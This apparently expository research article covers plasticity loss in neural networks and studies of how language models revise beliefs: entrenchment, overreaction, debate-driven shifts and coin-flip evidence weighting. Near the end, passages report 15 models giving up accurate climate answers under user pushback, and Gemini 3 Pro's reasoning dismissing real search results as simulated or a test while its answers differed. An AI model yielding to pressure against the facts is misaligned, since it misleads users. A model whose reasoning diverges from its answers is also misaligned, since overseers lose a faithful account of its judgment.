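Dohare and colleagues found three changes in networks that had lost plasticity. One was a growing number of inactive units. A common type of unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the sum is well below zero for every training example, a small change to the incoming weights doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change those weights. In a test on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, up to 25% of the units had become inactive after 800 tasks.

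Weights also grew, which can slow gradient descent by making the error very sensitive to some weight changes and almost insensitive to others. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe a more direct effect in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Doubling all the weights in such a network can leave its output unchanged while halving the gradient. Because the weights are also twice as large, each step of plain gradient descent then changes them by a quarter as much relative to their size.

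The third change was a fall in effective rank, which measures how many independent signals a layer carries. A layer with four equally strong signals has an effective rank of 4. If one signal has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A network may need only a few signals for one task, but it then has few others to use when it starts the next task.

These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse but left all three measures about the same.

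### How far this resembles a strong prior

Training repeatedly on the same data is like counting the same evidence many times. Suppose the first ten flips of the 70% coin give five heads and five tails. If a Bayesian learner counts each flip once, the true hypothesis falls 0.87 nats behind the fair-coin hypothesis, and the learner needs about 11 more flips on average to close the gap. If it counts those ten flips 1,000 times, the gap grows to 872 nats and takes about 10,600 more flips to close. The primed SAC agent used each of its first 100 observations at least 1,000 times on average. Fully resetting the agent while keeping its replay buffer is like returning to the original prior and reconsidering all the evidence.

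But even after counting those ten flips 1,000 times, the Bayesian learner still gains 0.082 nats per flip toward the truth, however far behind the truth is. A network with dead units or very large weights changes less in response to the same observation, so there may be no amount of further data that guarantees recovery. Bayes' rule also gives the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in, so two Bayesian learners with the same prior and data always agree. But when a new SAC agent with the same structure as the failing one started with that agent's data, only the new agent learned.

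The network could still represent the better policy, and nobody had given that policy a low probability, but gradient descent didn't reach it from the agent's weights. Permanently dead units are a partial exception, because they reduce what a network can represent. The closest equivalent to a wider mixture is a larger network, which helps only to some extent. On the scrambled digits, Dohare and colleagues tried up to 10,000 units per layer and still found some loss of plasticity.

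### The search for a cause

According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) attributes this loss to a collapse in the curvature of the error surface, which leaves few directions in which changing the weights has much effect. But *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) compares two networks whose curvature was similar by one common measure, and only one of them kept its accuracy.

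Small weights can also be misleading. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that inactive units receive no gradient to counteract it, so their weights shrink. A low average weight size can therefore mean that much of the network has stopped working.

Lyle and colleagues attribute primacy bias to a failure to learn new features. The network fits new data by recombining the features it already has, even if they suit that data badly. To let training overwrite old features, they keep the overall size of the weights fixed and temporarily raise the learning rate. They trained image classifiers first on 10%, 50% or 100% of a dataset and then on all of it. Starting with a small subset normally lowers the final accuracy, but with this method the size of the subset made no difference. In Atari games with a high replay ratio, the method worked best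 when they raised the learning rate repeatedly early on and then kept it low. Continuing to raise it made learning unstable in some games.

Experiments may also exaggerate the problem by changing tasks abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) blended each task into the next and found much less loss of plasticity. But gradual change doesn't always prevent the loss. In one of Dohare and colleagues' tests, the networks' errors still grew when only one bit of the input pattern changed at a time.

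### Do large language models lose plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens for each language. After each full round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. In the larger models, the earlier languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually every model learned it more slowly, though the effect was fairly small.

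Larger models lost plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula in which doubling the number of parameters delays the start of the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a start after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, but both figures are far outside the range they tested. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the loss doesn't require a change of task. None of the usual indicators matched the decline in every model. In the model with 106 million parameters, the average weight shrank for 12 rounds while learning got worse.

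*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. The mechanism seems different from the one in Dohare and colleagues' networks, which responded too little to new data. Longer training made OLMo-1B more fragile, so the same change to its weights destroyed more of what it had learned.

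Developers can make later learning easier by changing the original training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the strength of weight decay in models with up to 4 billion parameters. One model with a billion parameters predicted text best when originally trained with the usual setting of 0.1, but did best after fine-tuning when originally trained with 0.3.

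Reinforcement learning can also leave a language model close to where it started. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for correct answers to mathematics problems. On a harder test, the original model solved 68.8% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts. Training on easy problems lowered this share to 66.4%, and training on hard ones raised it to 69.9%, although the hard problems brought little improvement during training. The model's starting point resembles a strong prior more closely here, because a language model does give every possible answer a probability, and it earns no reward for a correct answer until it happens to produce one.

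When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems for four times as long, the model solved a growing number of problems that the original model had never solved. The share of all problems it solved still fell, because it was forgetting how to solve easier ones.

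## Language models tested for belief revision

A language model gets its prior from its training text, much as the regression networks got theirs from their training tasks. Nobody can write that prior down, so researchers can't calculate the correct posterior to compare with the model's answer. Most of their work relies instead on a property that Bayesian beliefs have whatever the prior.

### Updates that nobody should be able to predict

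A Bayesian's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after the next observation. The learner in the first section gave a weight of 0.5 to the 70% coin and 0.5 to the fair coin, so it expected heads with probability 0.60. Heads would raise its weight on the 70% coin to 0.583 and tails would lower it to 0.375. The average is

0.60 × 0.583 + 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.50

which is where it started. A sequence with this property is a martingale. The learner knows that its belief will move, but not in which direction on average.

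Now suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and ends on average at 0.88, whatever the evidence. A Bayesian that expected to end at 0.88 would already be there. If the same model moves from 0.2 to 0.12 on claims that it doubts, its updates strengthen whatever view it started with, which researchers call entrenchment. To measure it, they collect many pairs of beliefs and fit a straight line:

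change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

In this example, M is (0.08 + 0.08)/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.27. A positive M indicates entrenchment, and a negative M indicates overreaction, where the model moves too far from its earlier view.

The test misses a model that never changes its mind, because its updates are all zero and so M is zero. The agent that declined every coin bet would therefore pass. The test can also fail an agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly, because the martingale property concerns the agent's own expectations, whereas researchers average over real questions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on each of a hundred questions, and the answer is "yes" to only 60. If it then sees conclusive evidence on every question, its average belief falls to 0.6. Someone who knew the model was overconfident could have predicted this fall, and the test would count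 the correction as overreaction.

### Entrenchment while a model reasons

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered three kinds of question:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, with outcomes that postdated the models' training
- disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView
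- whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews

Each model reasoned step by step (chain of thought) in half of the tests, and two copies of it debated each other in the other half. A second model, GPT-4o, acted as judge and assigned a probability at the start and after every step. He and colleagues preferred this to asking the models for their confidence, because such answers are often unreliable. The judge's probabilities correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72. But the judge was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the scores partly reflect how convincing the reasoning was to another model.

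With chain of thought, the score M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. M applies to a single reasoning step, and small scores can add up over several steps. The last column of the table shows how beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 would change if the average score applied at each of five steps.

| Questions | Average score per step | Gap after five steps, starting from 0.20 |
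|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.24 |
| Paper reviews | 0.086 | 0.30 |
| Disputed opinions | 0.103 | 0.33 |

Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped. The average entrenchment score across all tests was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. Debate worked better for forecasting, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched model.

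In forecasting, He and colleagues found that entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In their fitted line for chain-of-thought forecasts, setups with M at zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with M at 0.04 did worse. They found no such association for paper reviews and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth.

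These results concern how models respond to their own reasoning. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the models received no new evidence between the first and last probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether an entrenched model would recover if given some.

### Overreaction to experimental results

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that received new evidence as they searched for the best combination of ingredients or conditions in seven chemistry and biology datasets. In one task, a model chose among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. It picked five, saw their measured results, and repeated this for ten rounds.

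Akke and colleagues measured belief in two ways. For stated belief, a judge read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability that each option, such as each ligand, belonged to the best combination. For behaviour, they calculated a second set of probabilities from the experiments the model chose. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76, though the judge could see the final choices in some of the reasoning, which may have raised this figure. Despite this agreement, the model left out an option with the highest stated belief in 35% of the batches.

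On both measures M was negative, so the models overreacted. A second test, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove, gave the same result. For a Bayesian the two are equal on average:

sum of squared changes in the probabilities = fall in (1 − sum of squared probabilities)

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 on a yes-or-no question has moved 0.64 by this measure but is as uncertain as when it started. In every round, the models in the study moved further than their gain in certainty justified, which is the evidence that they overreacted. Their first update was about three times as large as later ones, and Akke and colleagues conclude from this that the first results overwrote most of the prior. A large first update is not an error in itself, since a Bayesian's updates also tend to shrink as evidence accumulates.

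Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original martingale score. If the judge's first reading is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, and the difference looks like overreaction. In a simulation, an exact Bayesian with noisy readings scored −0.035. Their correction, which uses the reading from one round earlier, brought the score to 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

Overconfidence is harder to rule out. It makes even correct updates look like overreaction, and the stated beliefs were clearly too confident. Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. However, the models also overreacted in a "blind" version of each task, which counts against this explanation for the first update. The options in that version had unrelated names, such as types of car or bird, so the models had no chemical knowledge to be overconfident about.

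The models responded strongly to data but were still not good at finding the best option. On one dataset, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, with or without reasoning and statistical tools, so they saw little evidence about it. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning and usually chose the options they had said they would explore. But their choices stayed close to combinations they had already tried, and were no more novel when the models stated a stronger intention to explore.

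Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness. They tested it by removing the list of past results from the prompt, so the model could learn from the data only through a statistical tool. The model then favored uncertain options about as much as Thompson sampling does, although the effect on performance was unclear. Just telling a model to explore had no effect.

Context-stickiness may also explain an apparently contrary result. In 2025 Gupta, Hartford and Liu reported that language models searched just as well when the experimental results in their prompts were randomly shuffled, which suggests that the models ignored the results. Akke and colleagues reply that shuffling leaves the same list of past experiments in the prompt, and the models may be staying close to those experiments. If so, models that seem to overreact to evidence may partly be reacting to the presence of an option in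 the prompt.

### Shifts after debate and reading

Arguments can change a model's answers even when they contain no measurements. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled their context with text, and then asked the question again. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or did its own research online.

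The behavioural test was a practical task in which each available tool implied a position. A model that had argued for veganism, for example, might have to choose a restaurant. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer or the action changed.

| Model and task | Stated belief | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9 | 40.0 |
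| DeepSeek V3.1, debate | 44.4 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7 | 9.9 |

After a debate, GPT-5 changed its answers more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often. Stated beliefs mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers would miss some of the later change.

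The figure of 54.7% is less direct evidence against entrenchment than it seems, because the questions offered two sides, and a model that became more certain of its original side would give the same answer and count as unchanged. Geng and colleagues also used a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side on this scale after a debate, which rules out entrenchment on average in this setting.

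It is less clear whether GPT-5 was wrong to change its position, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answer. An opponent instructed to argue for one side will do so whether or not that side is right, so its disagreement alone is almost no evidence. A good argument can still be a reason to change one's mind. Factual questions make a cleaner test. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate under social pressure from users who pushed back. This doesn't establish that the models would act on the false claims.

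### Equal forecasts that respond differently

A forecast alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of heads on the next flip after either one head in two flips or 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first forecast to 60% but the second only to 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this to measure what they call the weight of a belief, the number of new observations it is worth. They gave nine open models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the results of up to 64 coin flips. Sometimes the prompt listed every flip, and sometimes it gave only the number of heads and tails. To an ideal observer these are the same evidence. Then they added new flips, usually 16, and compared the influence of the old evidence with that of the new:

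weight = number of new flips × (influence of old evidence / influence of new evidence)

The correct weight for 64 old flips is 64. The models gave them a weight of 20 to 53 when they were presented as a full list, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. Suppose 32 of the 64 old flips and 12 of the 16 new flips were heads. If we ignore the small influence of the observer's own prior, the estimates should be as follows.

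| Weight given to the 64 old flips | Estimate after 12 heads in 16 new flips |
|---|---|
| 9 (lowest for a summary) | 66% |
| 20 (lowest for a list) | 61% |
| 64 (correct) | 55% |
| 151 (highest for a summary) | 52% |

Larger models were no closer to 64. The weight of 9 came from the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 flips. When asked for the probability of heads on the next flip, it gave the same summary a weight of 25.

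The choice of question could even make a belief look dogmatic. Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that a source had reported a particular probability of heads. Under the first question, 16 contrary flips did not change the model's estimate. Under the second, the report carried only as much weight as 54 flips, so the model did revise its estimate. A test that used only one question could therefore suggest either that the model ignores evidence or that it learns from it.

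Models' stated beliefs also differed from their predictions. Li and colleagues measured both the estimate a model gave in words and the probability it assigned to heads as the next item in the sequence. When Llama-3.1-8B was given a list of 64 flips, its next-item prediction closely followed the share of heads, but its stated estimate of the expected number of heads hardly changed. When it was given a reported probability, its stated estimate followed the report, but its next-item prediction did not.

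Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no running count of their evidence and instead work out its weight from the text each time. Results from written reasoning support this. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new flips and answered from the total. They then gave 64 flips a weight between 58 and 67, whether the flips were listed or summarized. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, though Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list.

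In this task, the models could already state the right forecast, so a wider mixture would not help. They failed to carry forward how much evidence supported the forecast, and writing out the arithmetic fixed that.

The order of the evidence also matters, although it wouldn't affect a Bayesian's posterior. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moved one strong piece of evidence to different places in an otherwise identical prompt. Placing it first instead of later changed one model's resulting odds by a factor of about 1.26.

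### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most in what happened between the two measurements. The models tested by He and colleagues produced more of their own reasoning, while those tested by Akke and colleagues received experimental results. The same model could strengthen its opinion as it thinks and then drop it when data arrive. Akke and colleagues explain the conflict in roughly this way, noting that earlier studies had found entrenchment where models had rich knowledge and no data. In their own tasks, models had rich knowledge and a little data, and the data influenced them more.

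The noise correction doesn't reconcile the two studies. Independent errors by the judge lower the score, so correcting He and colleagues' figures would probably make the entrenchment look stronger. But if a judge's judgments become more extreme simply because it has read more text on one side, it will record entrenchment that the model doesn't have.

The models may also differ. He and colleagues tested systems from 2024 and 2025, and the least entrenched was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Akke and colleagues measured beliefs only in newer reasoning models, and the two studies had no model in common. Qwen3.5-397B was tested in both the biochemical study and the coin study. In the coin study, it gave 64 old flips a weight of 27 or less, so it overreacted to new ones, which agrees with the biochemical result. But it answered the coin questions without written reasoning, and most of that error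 disappeared in three other Qwen models once they reasoned.

A direct test would give the same models forecasting questions, add news between the two measurements, and correct for the judge's errors. He and colleagues propose something similar and point out that the main difficulty is keeping the news from giving away the answer.

### A deployed model that doubted the date

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and users soon noticed that it treated the present as fiction in its reasoning. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that a newsletter writer asked the model to edit an article about recent events and found the article described in its reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario".

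Access to a search engine did not always help. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, another user recounts asking the model in February 2026 who led the US Department of War. The model searched the web and found news stories from 2026, but in its reasoning it dismissed them as "alternate reality or satire". In the reasoning from other conversations, it described real search results as simulated and suggested that somebody was testing it.

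The model's answers were much better than its reasoning. It answered the question about the Department of War correctly, and the user reports that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it took extra time and text to do so. Its answers suggested that it had accepted the evidence, even though its reasoning appeared to reject it.

The reasoning makes some sense as a Bayesian update. Most of the training text that mentioned 2026 must have been fiction or forecasts, so more of the same was a reasonable prediction. A test with invented news stories would produce much the same search results as the real 2026, so the results barely change the odds between the two hypotheses, and more searches of the same kind don't help. The overconfident artist's theory survived for a similar reason. The model's hypotheses already included the true date, so adding more would not have helped.

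In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced the problem to a late stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The team trained the base version of a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The trained model often doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the example responses, but rarely did when the responses came from Olmo's training data.

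Most of the effect came from the small share of prompts that mentioned dates. Using Olmo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the problem, but deleting those prompts from the Gemini set barely helped. The team isn't sure why, but Gemini's other responses may contain a milder form of the same pattern, which the model extends to dates unless it is given examples of the correct behaviour.
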